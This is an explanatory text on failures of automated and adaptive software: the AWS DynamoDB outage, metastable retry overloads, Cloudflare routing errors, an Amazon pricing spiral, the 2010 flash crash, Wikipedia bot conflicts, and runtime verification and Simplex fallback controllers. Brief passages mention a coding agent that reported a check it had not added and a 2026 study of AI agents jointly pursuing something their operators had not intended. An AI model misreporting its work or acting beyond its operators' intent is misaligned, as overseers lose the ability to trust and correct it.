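Enactor A's check was correct when A made it but out of date by step 5. Enactor B correctly identified plan 110 as very old. The designers had allowed for an older plan briefly replacing a newer one, because the next update would correct it, but they had not expected a plan so old that the clean-up would delete it while it was in use.

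This is a race condition because the same actions would have been harmless in almost any other order. Of the three failures in the web service, it most resembles the conflict between commitments. A was committed to finishing its plan and B to removing old plans, and together they produced an outcome that neither rule specified. Unlike the speed and budget agents, A and B had compatible goals. A needed a better release condition, such as a second check immediately before each change, so that it would abandon a plan that was no longer useful.

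The frequency of new plans also contributed. Howard said that most of them came from routine changes in capacity and traffic, which could have waited, and that the fault would never have surfaced with fewer plans. The clean-up measured a plan's age by the number of newer plans, so each unnecessary plan brought A's plan closer to deletion.

### Why the automation could not repair the result

The enactors constantly look for new plans, so the next plan should have restored the addresses quickly. But each update also changes a rollback record, which identifies the plan engineers should return to if the new one is bad, and DNS accepts both changes or neither. With the active plan gone, the rollback record would have had to point to nothing. The code could not handle that, so every later update failed.

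DNS sent customers' computers a valid reply containing no addresses, rather than an error message. The DynamoDB team received hundreds of alarms, and the one that pointed directly to the cause got lost among the rest. In the transcript, Howard says it took 15 minutes to sort through them, but the times he gives for the start of the outage and the diagnosis are 50 minutes apart, as are those from AWS. The "15" may be a mishearing of "50".

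The team had given every DNS record a long random identifier, which made the records hard for tired people to tell apart. Many of the team's repair tools also relied on the enactors. The engineers had to restore some internal tools before they could install a healthy set of records themselves. Some customers waited another 15 minutes because DNS caches had stored the empty reply.

### Two enactors or three

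AWS's written account mentions only two enactors, the delayed one and the one that cleaned up. Howard describes three: one has finished installing plan 145 and is cleaning up, another is about to install plan 146, and the third is still working on the old plan.

The two accounts are compatible, because the deletion needs only the delayed enactor and the clean-up. The enactor with plan 146 is important because it had a good plan ready and could have ended the outage almost immediately if the rollback record had not blocked it. The written version probably leaves this enactor out for simplicity, though neither account explains the difference.

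Howard also explained what AWS had meant by "unusually high delays". Each endpoint has a lock, and only the enactor holding it may change the endpoint's records. An enactor that fails to get the lock waits before trying again. These failures are normally spread evenly across the three enactors, but this time one enactor failed several times in a row and fell behind. The lock correctly prevented two enactors from changing an endpoint at once, but it did not check whether the holder's plan was still current.

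### Leases that timed out before renewal

The second stage affected EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. EC2's management software can start new virtual machines on a physical server only while it holds an active lease, a time-limited commitment, on that server. It keeps the lease by checking the server's state every few minutes, and this check depends on DynamoDB. During the database outage, leases across the region gradually expired. Virtual machines already running continued to work, but new ones could not start.

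When DynamoDB recovered at 2:25 a.m., the managers tried to establish new leases with a very large number of servers. The work took so long that attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

Suppose a manager can complete 100 leases a minute, and an attempt to grant a lease times out if it takes longer than ten minutes. If 5,000 servers need leases and the manager divides its time equally among them, each attempt is only a fifth complete when it times out. The manager then starts again, so it is always busy but never completes a lease. If it handled 1,000 servers at a time, it would finish all 5,000 in 50 minutes.

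The engineers had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other measures, they limited incoming work and restarted some of the managers, which emptied the queues. All the servers had leases again by 5:28 a.m., about three hours after the database recovered.

This stage resembles the feedback loop that amplifies its own error. More missing leases led to more attempts, which left less time for each attempt. But the number of leases stayed too low until the engineers intervened, rather than swinging up and down like the number of servers in the web service.

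### Health checks that removed healthy capacity

The third stage began with another backlog. A separate system, which sends each new virtual machine its network settings, had hours of delayed changes to process. From 5:28 a.m., machines could start, but many could not yet communicate with others.

AWS's Network Load Balancer regularly tests the machines behind it and removes any that fail. During the backlog, it put new machines into service before their network settings had fully arrived. Some healthy machines failed a test and then passed a later one, so the load balancer kept removing machines from DNS and returning them.

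This switching put extra load on the system that ran the tests, and the tests began to run late. The delays triggered automatic failover, a stronger response that directs traffic away from an entire site, so some customers lost working capacity. At 9:36 a.m., engineers turned off automatic failover, which brought all the healthy machines back into service and ended the connection errors.

Of the three stages, this one most resembles the unstable loop, because it had a repeated measurement, a correction and a swing. AWS has not published the figures needed to calculate gain and delay, as was possible for the server loop. The measurements were wrong as well as late, so a smaller correction would have reduced the damage without removing its cause. AWS has since announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover.

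Automatic repairs caused trouble in other services too. Redshift, a data warehouse, replaces the machines in a cluster when their credentials expire. With no new machines available, the replacements stalled and left the clusters unable to answer queries. Operators restored the last of them at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October. The customer support website moved to another region as planned, but then blocked legitimate users because an account-data system returned invalid data. The website was designed to bypass that system only if it failed to respond.

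### Reading the code after the outage

These systems changed data, such as plans, leases and health records, but not their own code. The engineers could therefore read the program that had run, which the engineer with the billing routine could not do. They had a tested fix for the race condition within two days.

Reproducing the failure was harder. Howard said that a test might run a million times without producing the necessary order of events. To reconstruct that order, the team had to match timestamps across megabytes of logs from three systems. Amazon Q, an AI assistant, found an anomaly at 11:49:33 p.m. Pacific time. The outage had begun more than half a minute earlier, so the anomaly was an effect rather than the cause, but it still helped the team narrow the search.

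The engineers then modeled the system mathematically and found that the original design was correct. Over the years, the code had departed from that design in small details, so the rules each enactor followed differed slightly from those its designers had checked.

### Metastable failures

AWS removed the original cause of the lease problem when it restored DynamoDB, but the problem continued for another three hours. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) presents a general framework for such failures, with examples from years of operating large systems.

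A metastable failure starts with a **trigger**, such as a burst of traffic or a loss of capacity, that temporarily overloads the system. A **sustaining effect** is a feedback loop that keeps the system overloaded after the trigger has gone. In the second stage of the AWS outage, the trigger was the loss of the database and the sustaining effect was the cycle of attempts that timed out.

The empty DNS record was a different kind of failure because it persisted without any overload. The extra load from the health checks could have sustained the problem, but network settings were still arriving late when engineers turned failover off, so nobody can tell whether the problem would have outlasted its trigger.

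Bronson and colleagues described three states. A **stable** system recovers from any overload once the trigger ends. A **vulnerable** system works normally, but a strong enough trigger can push it into **metastable failure**, in which it does very little useful work. Operators usually choose to run in the vulnerable state because it costs less. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the service can handle 3,000. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. Its replies then arrive too late to refill the cache, so the database stays overloaded.

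Brooker (2021), an engineer at AWS, welcomed the attention to the problem but thought Bronson and colleagues had overstated its novelty, since similar failures are known in control engineering, health care and operations research.

### Retry overload

Repeated requests are the most common reason an outage continues after its original cause has ended. In an example by Huang and colleagues, a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Interference from another program reduces its capacity to 600. Customers' programs then repeat their failed requests, which doubles the load to 1,400. When the interference ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the service remains overloaded.

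The overload persists because the service keeps processing requests that customers' programs have stopped waiting for. Suppose each program waits one second for an answer, retries once and then gives up, while the service processes its queue in order. If the interference lasts ten seconds, the queue develops as follows.

| Time | Capacity per second | New requests per second | Retries per second | Queue |
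|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s, interference begins | 600 | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 s, waiting time reaches one second | 600 | 700 | 0 | 600 |
| 7 s, retries begin | 600 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| 10 s, interference ends | 1,000 | 700 | 700 | 3,100 |
| 20 s | 1,000 | 700 | 700 | 7,100 |

At 20 seconds, the service is answering requests at its full capacity of 1,000 a second, but every answer comes too late. If the interference had lasted only five seconds, the queue would have reached 500 and emptied in less than two seconds. The outcome here depends on how long the interference lasts, whereas in the simple server loop, gain and delay determine whether errors grow, regardless of the size of the first error.

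Reducing traffic helps only if engineers cut it enough. If they cut new requests from 700 to 600 a second, retries bring the total to 1,200 and the queue keeps growing. If they cut them to 400, the total is 800 and the queue shrinks. After about half a minute, answers arrive on time again, retries stop and the full traffic can return. Emptying the queue also works, because new requests then get prompt answers. This is why restarting the server managers helped AWS.

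According to Huang and colleagues, a service is in the stable state only if its normal load is below its normal capacity divided by the largest possible amplification. One retry can double the load, so the example service is fully safe only below 500 requests a second. With four retries the limit falls to 200, and with unlimited retries no load is safe.

They also produced this failure deliberately with MongoDB, a widely used database, on three servers. The client sent about 6,200 requests a second, waited up to three seconds for each answer and retried up to four times. The system recovered after the researchers cut the main server's processor capacity by 78% for ten seconds, but after an 80% cut it did not recover during the 500-second run. In that run, attempted requests peaked at about 20,000 a second, while successful ones fell to about 600. Shortening the disturbance from ten seconds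 to nine prevented the failure, and so did reducing the original load by about 30%.

Testing only the 78% disturbance would have given an operator little warning of what a slightly larger one could do. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models, simulators and service emulators to help engineers predict the conditions that make a service vulnerable.

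### The incidents that researchers have collected

To find out how common such failures are, Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures. They added one from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 across 11 organisations. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure had four each, and the rest came from others including IBM, Spotify and Elasticsearch.

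Retries kept the failure going in more than half of the 21 public cases. Other causes of prolonged failure included resource-intensive error handling, programs waiting for the same lock, and servers that repeatedly elected a new leader. At Spotify, the service wrote extra log entries for each request that timed out, which added to its work when it was already overloaded.

About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, which included faulty configurations, faulty releases and undetected older bugs. Load spikes contributed to about 35% of incidents. Nearly half the incidents had more than one trigger, so an operator who prepares for each trigger separately may still be unprepared when several occur together.

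The Twitter case began with a planned test at peak load on a busy day. Longer queues left more objects in memory, so the program spent more time on garbage collection, the process that frees memory no longer in use. This slowed its main work and lengthened the queues further. The success rate kept falling even after operators had cut the load to more than 20% below its level before the test. It stopped falling only after they had turned away enough work, and it stayed below its target until they restarted the service. Other engineers had met similar incidents several times and responded by speeding up other services, changing memory settings or adding servers. These measures made the system less vulnerable but did not remove the feedback loop.

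Many reports gave few details, so Huang and colleagues had to use their judgement, and they marked some cases as only plausible. They searched for particular signs, including retries, growing queues and engineers turning traffic away. This method finds overloads well but probably misses other kinds of self-sustaining failure, so the large share of retries may partly result from how they searched.

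### Clean-up and routing errors at Cloudflare in 2026

At Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, automation also removed addresses that were still in use. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reports that a change to the company's address management withdrew some customers' routes from the internet. These customers had brought their own blocks of addresses, which Cloudflare announced to other networks through BGP. According to Cyber Security News, the outage lasted six hours and seven minutes and affected 25% of such blocks.

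Cloudflare had introduced an automatic task to replace the dangerous manual job of removing old address blocks. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) explains that the task queried another program for the blocks awaiting deletion. Because the programs mishandled the "awaiting deletion" condition, the query returned all the blocks, and the task began deleting them.

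The AWS and Cloudflare clean-ups both deleted something without making sure it was no longer in use. But the Cloudflare error did not depend on unusual timing, so a test with a few active blocks should have revealed it. It was an ordinary bug in a program with permission to delete customers' routes and involved neither a feedback loop nor conflicting commitments.

Cloudflare also reported that on 22 January 2026, an error in an automated routing configuration caused a router in Miami to announce routes it should not have. These incidents add little to the evidence on adaptive software, but they confirm that automation can spread a simple mistake before anyone can question it.

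### What public reports leave out

AWS promises a public summary only for problems with broad and significant effects on customers, and it lists 18 such events from April 2011 to October 2025. Huang and colleagues attribute at least four of 15 major AWS outages in the decade before their study to metastable failures. That share covers only outages serious enough to report, so it doesn't measure how often a retry loop starts and dies out.

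The DynamoDB automation manages hundreds of thousands of DNS records and had worked for years before the outage. It may have corrected many small errors, including older plans that briefly replaced newer ones. No public report counts these corrections, so nobody outside AWS can calculate how many outages the automation prevents for each one it causes. There is also no comparable service whose staff update all the records by hand.

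InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes a consultant, Roman Siewko, who put availability at 99.84% over the year to 25 October 2025 and 99.95% over five years, or about 14 hours of downtime in one year and 22 in five. By these figures, a single outage caused well over half of the five-year downtime, so the same automation would have looked much safer in a study that ended a week earlier.

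The collection by Huang and colleagues includes one incident that ended without drastic measures. A large burst of resource-intensive operations hit a database cluster running at only 10% to 30% of capacity and set off retries. The cluster recovered when the burst ended, after about ten minutes. By the researchers' definition, this was not a metastable failure, because the overload did not outlast its trigger. Similar recoveries may be common, but few companies publish reports on incidents this short.

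## Pricing programs, trading programs and editing bots in the field

All the programs behind the DynamoDB outage belonged to one company, whose engineers could read their logs and switch them off. In a market or on a public website, programs with different owners respond to each other's prices, trades or edits, and often nobody is responsible for the combined result.

### A $23.7 million book about flies

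In the spring of 2011, a member of Michael Eisen's biology laboratory tried to buy another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones, the cheaper of which cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how he kept reloading the page until he had worked out the pattern. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were evidently using programs with fixed rules:

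```
profnath:    price = 0.9983   × bordeebook's price
bordeebook:  price = 1.270589 × profnath's price
```

Profnath's price changed once a day, and bordeebook's followed several hours later. The two factors multiply to 1.2684, so each round raised both prices by about 27%. The table combines Eisen's figures with bordeebook's opening price from Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. The values marked "about" are calculated from the two rules.

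| Time | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| First day | $1,730,045.91 | $2,198,177.95 |
| End of the next day | about $2.78 million | $3,536,675.57 |
| 18 April, the peak | about $18.65 million | $23,698,655.93 |
| 19 April | $106.23 | $134.97 |

Bordeebook's price needed two rounds to get from $2.2 million to $3.5 million, and another eight take it to the peak. The climb must have begun much lower. If bordeebook's price was once $100, the number of rounds n is given by:

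```
100 × 1.2684^n = 23,698,655.93
n = ln(236,987) / ln(1.2684) ≈ 52
```

At one round a day, an ordinary price could therefore reach the peak in less than two months.

Eisen could only guess at the sellers' reasons. Profnath probably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitors. Bordeebook may not have had one, and may have relied on its much larger number of customer ratings to attract a buyer. It would then have had to buy the book elsewhere, so its price would have had to cover that cost. Each rule makes sense on its own, but no prices above zero satisfy both. Like the three networks that could never settle on their routes, the sellers could not reach a stable state, but their prices climbed instead of cycling.

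A price ceiling in either program would have stopped the climb. If bordeebook's price had been capped at $500, a climb from $100 would have ended in the seventh round, with profnath at $499.15. Factors with a product below one would also have prevented the climb, but given bordeebook's markup, profnath would have had to undercut by more than 21%. Prices would then have shrunk towards zero, so the sellers would have needed a floor instead.

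The form of the pricing rule also affects how fast prices rise. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) quotes a Financial Times report that sellers can set such software to stay, for example, $1 below their rivals. If profnath had stayed $1 below bordeebook, and bordeebook $27 above profnath, each round would have added only $26. The price would have taken more than 900,000 rounds to rise from $100 to its peak.

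Profnath's price dropped to $106.23 on 19 April, and Eisen assumed that somebody had finally noticed. Bordeebook's price soon fell to $134.97, again 1.27059 times profnath's, so its program was apparently still using the old rule. If profnath's program had gone back to its own old rule, the price would have passed the earlier peak after another 51 rounds.

The harm was small, since buyers could still get a used copy. Eisen doubted this was the only such spiral, and a reader of his post pointed to another possible case. According to the blog The Late Age of Print, Amazon was listing a paperback of the actress Lana Turner's autobiography for $900 million that April, though nobody has shown that the cause was the same.

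### The market fall of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, the main US share indices were already more than 4% below the previous day's close when they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described what happened in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary.

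The fall began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a fall. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the sale finished. According to the CFTC, investors can choose such settings with a few clicks on a menu.

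| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | It falls by another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| about 2:51 | The program finishes selling, while prices are rising fast |
| about 3:00 | Most securities are back at normal prices |

The volume rule tied the program's selling to trading volume because a seller can usually sell more contracts in a busy market without pushing down the price. But the same contract can be traded many times, and each trade adds to the volume. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and hold few contracts for long, bought some of the first contracts and soon began to resell them. In the 14 seconds before the pause, they traded over 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, and ended up holding only about 200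 more. All this trading counted towards the volume that the selling program was following, so it sold faster.

A simplified calculation shows how strong this feedback can be. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute. If each contract the program sells changes hands only once, the program's sales settle at about 990 a minute. If traders pass each one on five more times, sales settle at about 1,960. At ten more times, they settle at 90,000, and at eleven they grow without limit, because each contract sold leads the program to sell more than one in the next minute. This is the same condition as in the book spiral, a product greater than one. Futures contracts are interchangeable, so nobody can trace how often traders passed on the ones this program sold, or tell whether the real market met that condition.

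Meanwhile, the buy orders available to absorb the sales were disappearing. Orders to buy the E-mini fell from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion before the program started and about $58 million at 2:45. The program measured only trading volume, which was rising, so it did not detect the fall in demand.

A second wave hit individual shares. Many trading firms had systems that stopped automatically after a large price movement so that staff could check what was happening. One firm stopping has little effect, but when many stopped at once, some shares had almost no buyers or sellers left. Orders to trade at any price were then matched with placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, and a few shares traded at a penny or $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, across over 300 securities, that were made at prices at least 60% away from those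 at 2:40. Over 98% of all shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 stayed within 10% of their earlier price.

### The dispute over the cause

The regulators' staffs concluded that a large automated sale can trigger extreme price movements in a market under stress, especially if the program ignores price. In the 12 months before the fall, the same company had sold at least as many contracts in a single day, using manual trading and programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 took more than five hours that day, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. The comparison supports the staffs' view, but the markets were also much more nervous on 6 May, so it doesn't show how much of the fall was due to the program's selling rule.

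CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) gave the selling program less prominence in *Crash Cart*, his statement on the report. He wrote that "there was no one culprit" and pointed to bad economic news from Europe, high volatility and a shortage of buyers before the program's sales sent the market "into shock".

The report does not name the seller, but the press widely identified it as the fund manager Waddell & Reed. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* carries a denial that the trades were disruptive, on the grounds that the E-mini rallied during them. It did rally during the last few minutes of the trades. The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the remaining 40,000 or so afterwards, at more than twice the earlier rate, while prices were recovering. Fast selling was therefore not enough to cause a crash when buyers were present, though it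 may have been enough without them. Up to 2:45, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought, and the program alone sold more than that.

Other researchers classified more than 15,000 trading accounts in the E-mini records and concluded that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. By trading ahead of slower participants, these traders raised the cost of staying in the market. Traditional market makers, who normally buy when others want to sell, then kept holdings too small to offset a sudden imbalance. On this account, a large enough sale can cause a crash even if every trader behaves as usual.

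In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can accept. He had done this on many days, including 6 May 2010, and pleaded guilty in 2016. A large fake order to sell can lower the price by making other traders expect a fall. But cancelled orders do not count as trades, so they could not have sped up the selling program directly. Sarao's plea established that he had manipulated the market, but it left open whether the crash would have happened without him.

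These explanations are compatible. The selling program could have created the pressure, high-frequency trading could have amplified it, and the nervous market could have allowed both to matter. The evidence for the feedback is good, because the program's rule is known and the records show the trading it responded to. How much each factor contributed is uncertain, because nobody can rerun the afternoon without one of them.

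### Wikipedia bots that undo each other's edits

Wikipedia's editors run bots, programs with their own accounts, for repetitive work such as repairing links. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) examines how often these bots undid each other's edits in 13 language editions during the encyclopedia's first ten years. The study counts any edit that restored an earlier version of an article as a reversal.

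On English Wikipedia, a bot reversed other bots' edits 105 times on average, while a human editor reversed other humans' edits three times. Bots were also much more likely than humans to reverse each other in turn, and some exchanges continued for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots designed to be useful could continually undo each other's edits, and suggested that their owners lacked a formal way to coordinate.

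The contrast between 105 and three is misleading by itself because bots make far more edits. On English Wikipedia, only about 0.2% of bots' edits reversed another bot's edit, while 7.9% of humans' edits reversed another human's. Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledge that the higher count does not mean bots fight more, but they still treated a reversal as a sign of disagreement. Geiger and Halfaker (2017) tested that assumption in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*.

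Their most striking example is Addbot, which undid 146,614 contributions by other bots in less than three weeks in March 2013. For years, bots had maintained lists of links from each article to its versions in other languages. Wikipedia then moved these links to a central database, and Addbot removed the old lists. A committee of volunteers, the Bot Approvals Group, had approved the job in advance. No bot was restoring the old links, and nobody had a reason to keep them.

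In another common case, an editor renames an article from A to B. The old title becomes a redirect, a page that sends readers to the new one. Other redirects to A then need two jumps to reach the article, so a bot points them straight to B. Seven months later, another editor may restore the title A, and a second bot points the redirects back. The second bot's edits exactly reverse the first's, although both bots may be running the same code and any disagreement is between the human editors.

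Geiger and Halfaker collected 561,936 cases of one bot reversing another's edit in the articles of seven language editions of Wikipedia, up to the end of 2016. They sorted the cases by searching the bots' edit comments for over 60 patterns, and checked samples by hand. Maintenance of redirects and language links accounted for 95.8% of the cases. In nearly 94% of cases, the reversed bot never reversed the other bot on the same page.

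These data give two estimates of conflict. The cautious estimate, at most 4%, includes every reversal that could not be classified. The lower one, about 0.5%, counts only reversals that were unexplained or known to be conflicts, and only where the same two bots reversed each other more than once on a page, within 180 days of the original edit.

The lower figure could be too low. If one bot spread bad edits across thousands of pages and another removed each of them once, their conflict would not meet the test of repeated reversals. The notes can also be wrong, because they record what a developer expected the bot to do. The mass removal of language links in 2013 raised the number of harmless reversals in the data, so the share of conflicts may have been higher before then. Geiger and Halfaker are experienced Wikipedia contributors, one of them employed by the foundation that runs the site.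 This helped them interpret the edits but may have given them a stake in the answer. They published their data and code, so others can check the classification.

The raw count is still a poor measure of conflict, because even at 4%, 24 of every 25 reversals would have been something other than conflict.

### Real conflicts between bots

The study also found bots that did fight over the content of articles:

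| Bots | What happened | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathbot and FrescoBot | One wrote links in a long form and the other shortened them, with 41 back-and-forth reversals from 2010 to 2012 | A developer changed the code after another editor raised the matter |
| AnomieBOT and CyberBot II | One repaired references and the other damaged them again, with 396 reversals on 15 pages | The developer of CyberBot II found and fixed a bug |
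| RussBot and Cydebot | They moved pages back and forth between two categories after an administrator had updated the instructions for only one bot | RussBot's developer removed the outdated instruction |

Mathbot and FrescoBot each did its assigned task, but the tasks conflicted. CyberBot II was meant to rescue references with dead links, but it deleted parts of those references while still reporting rescues in its notes, much like the coding agent that reported a check it had not added. RussBot was following an instruction that no longer served its purpose. A count of reversals does not distinguish these three cases, although the first requires changing a task, the second correcting a program and the third updating an instruction.

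Geiger and Halfaker found no conflict between bots that Wikipedia's editors had failed to notice and resolve. Mathbot and FrescoBot were in conflict for more than two years, but only over forms of link that looked the same to readers. AnomieBOT and CyberBot II were damaging references, but their 41 reversals on one page all happened within four days.

### What a reversal leaves out

A reversal shows that something returned to an earlier state, but not whether any program was acting to prevent it. If one program adds ten servers to the web service every morning and another removes them every night, a log will show ten additions and ten removals a day. The speed and budget agents could produce the same log. To tell the two cases apart, an engineer has to know whether traffic changed in between, and whether either program would have acted differently without the other.

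Conflict can also occur without reversals. The two booksellers' rules were incompatible, but neither price fell before 19 April, so a count of reversals would have stayed at zero until the peak. Agents that do not conflict can still be unsafe. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an incident in which many AI agents worked together on something their operators had not intended.

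Researchers could classify the Wikipedia reversals because the site keeps every edit, most bots explain their edits, and bot owners have to state each task publicly when they apply for approval. Eisen had only two prices to work from, but he could deduce the pricing rules because they were simple and never changed. Pricing programs that rewrote themselves would not have simple, fixed rules.

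## Verification before and during operation

The engineers who build an adaptive program know its rules, so they can check before release whether it will meet its requirements. But a single check at that stage covers only the system and environment they had in mind at the time.

*Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2012) describes verification using three statements: S describes what the program does, D describes the assumptions about its surroundings, and R lists the requirements. Verification shows that S and D together imply R. If a supplier's service starts failing more often than D assumes, the proof remains valid, but the requirements may no longer hold. Maintenance staff can revise and retest an ordinary program, but an adaptive program changes S on its own, sometimes within seconds, so verification must be repeated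 while it runs.

### Configurations, transitions and the adaptation logic

In 2006, Zhang and Cheng treated an adaptive program as a set of ordinary programs with transitions between them. Engineers can then check that each of these programs meets its requirements, that each transition is safe, and that the adaptation logic, which chooses the transitions, always behaves acceptably.

The transition between two correct configurations can be unsafe, as in the earlier example of a component that issues security tokens and later verifies them. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) mentions proofs for three kinds of transition. In a one-point adaptation, the old component stops and the new one starts in a single step, which fails if any token is outstanding. In a guided adaptation, the old component stops issuing tokens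 and waits until clients have used the existing ones before the new one replaces it. In an overlap adaptation, the new component starts issuing tokens while the old one continues to verify its own.

There are far more transitions than configurations. A program with 64 configurations has 4,032 transitions, since it can move from each configuration to any of the other 63. Checking only the transition that the program is about to make takes much less computation, but the program can't adapt until the check finishes.

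A typical requirement for the adaptation logic is that every adaptation ends in either a valid configuration or a safe stop. Engineers can often check this before release, because the logic stays the same while the configurations change. *Software Engineering for Self-adaptive Systems*, which de Lemos, Garlan and colleagues wrote after a 2013 seminar, proposes combining such advance evidence with evidence that the system and its operators keep renewing. The new evidence must arrive in time, take limited resources to produce and be open to human inspection.

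### Recalculating reliability while the program runs

Run-time quantitative verification rechecks whether a program meets its requirements whenever the measurements change. The program keeps a probabilistic model of itself, often a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from each state to the next. A monitor updates these probabilities from the measurements. A probabilistic model checker then calculates whether the requirements still hold and, if they don't, which other configuration would satisfy them.

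Suppose each request to the web service needs step A and then step B, and 97% of requests must succeed.

| Situation | Calculation | Success | Requirement of 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 0.98 × 0.995 | 0.975 | met |
| A gets worse | 0.96 × 0.995 | 0.955 | not met |
| A gets worse, with one retry | (1 − 0.04²) × 0.995 | 0.993 | met |

The program therefore starts retrying step A. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on several things that the model leaves out.

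The measurement may be too rough. A needs a success rate of at least 97.5% to meet the requirement without retries. If the monitor has seen 500 requests and 96% succeeded, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 94% to 98%, so A may still be good enough. After 2,000 requests at the same success rate, the interval is about 95% to 97%, which is below what A needs, but collecting them takes four times as long and adds delay to the feedback loop.

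The calculation also assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. If A fails because of a fault that lasts several seconds, an immediate retry will probably fail too. The new configuration meets the requirement only if at least 37% of retries succeed.

Retries also add load, which may lower A's success rate below the fixed value used in the model. Suppose every 1% of extra calls raises A's failure rate by 0.8 percentage points. Retrying the first 4% of calls raises the failure rate to 7.2%, which causes more retries, until the rate settles at 20%. With one retry, A then succeeds 96% of the time, as often as it did without retries, but it handles 20% more calls. If every 1% of extra calls added a full percentage point, the failure rate would keep rising until nearly every call failed, even though the retries had passed verification.

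More accurate measurements would not correct the last of these errors, because the model does not link load to failure. In *Towards a Research Agenda for Understanding and Managing Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Weyns, Calinescu and colleagues report from a 2023 seminar that research had focused on unknown values in models and paid little attention to models with the wrong structure.

The calculation itself can be very cheap. In an example from Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, a medical system analyses patient data and sends an alarm after 12% of analyses. The probability that an analysis leads to a failed alarm must not exceed 0.005. Engineers can work out the formula for it before release:

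```
P = (1 − y) × 0.12 × x

x = failure rate of the alarm service      (0.04 at first)
y = failure rate of the analysis service   (0.0015 at first)
```

The initial values give 0.0048, which is acceptable. To check the requirement again, the program only has to insert new measurements, and the requirement fails once x exceeds about 0.042. Patients can also request alarms themselves, so a few failures of requested alarms may raise x past this limit before any alarm fails after an analysis. The program can then switch to another alarm service before such a failure occurs. *Supporting self-adaptation via quantitative verification and sensitivity analysis at run time*, by Filieri, Tamburrelli and Ghezzi, combines this kind of calculation with sensitivity analysis, which estimates how much each uncertain value affects the result.

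Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues tested run-time quantitative verification on power management, data-centre resource allocation and systems that choose among outside services. They report acceptable overheads for small and medium-sized systems but say larger ones need faster algorithms. Lotus@Runtime, a similar tool that *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes, updates the probabilities in its model and sends a notification when a property no longer holds, but it does not choose a new configuration.

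The method helps more with conflicting commitments than with the web service's other two failures, provided that one model includes all the commitments. A model with both the speed and budget requirements would show that no number of servers satisfies both. The method would not reveal an unstable loop if it checked each number of servers separately, because the swings happen between configurations. It also cannot check a newly written component until a person or program has modelled it.

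### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture limits the harm that a component can do, and it doesn't require a model of that component. Sha (2001) described the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". A complex controller that performs well normally runs the system, while a simple, verified one stands by. A safety check decides which controller's output to use, as shown in *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois slides based on Sha's.

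Sometimes the check can examine the output directly. If a fast but unproven routine returns a badly sorted list, a slower, proven routine can sort it again. In control systems, a single command rarely looks wrong by itself, so the check examines the state of the system instead. The complex controller may continue only while the simple one could still bring the system back to safety. The states from which it could do so form the safe region, and the simple controller must take over before the system leaves that region.

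To see what engineers must know to draw the edge of that region, suppose a routine that the web service wrote for itself chooses the number of servers. The simple controller can do only one thing, which is to start all the reserve servers. Engineers know the following:

- Traffic grows by at most 20 requests a second, every second.
- The safety check runs every 15 seconds.
- A reserve server takes 60 seconds to start.
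- Each server handles 100 requests a second.

In the worst case, traffic grows for 75 seconds before extra capacity is available, adding a total of 1,500 requests a second. The simple controller must therefore take over if a check finds fewer than 15 servers' worth of spare capacity. This margin assumes the self-written routine cannot shut down servers between checks. If it can, the margin must cover those servers too.

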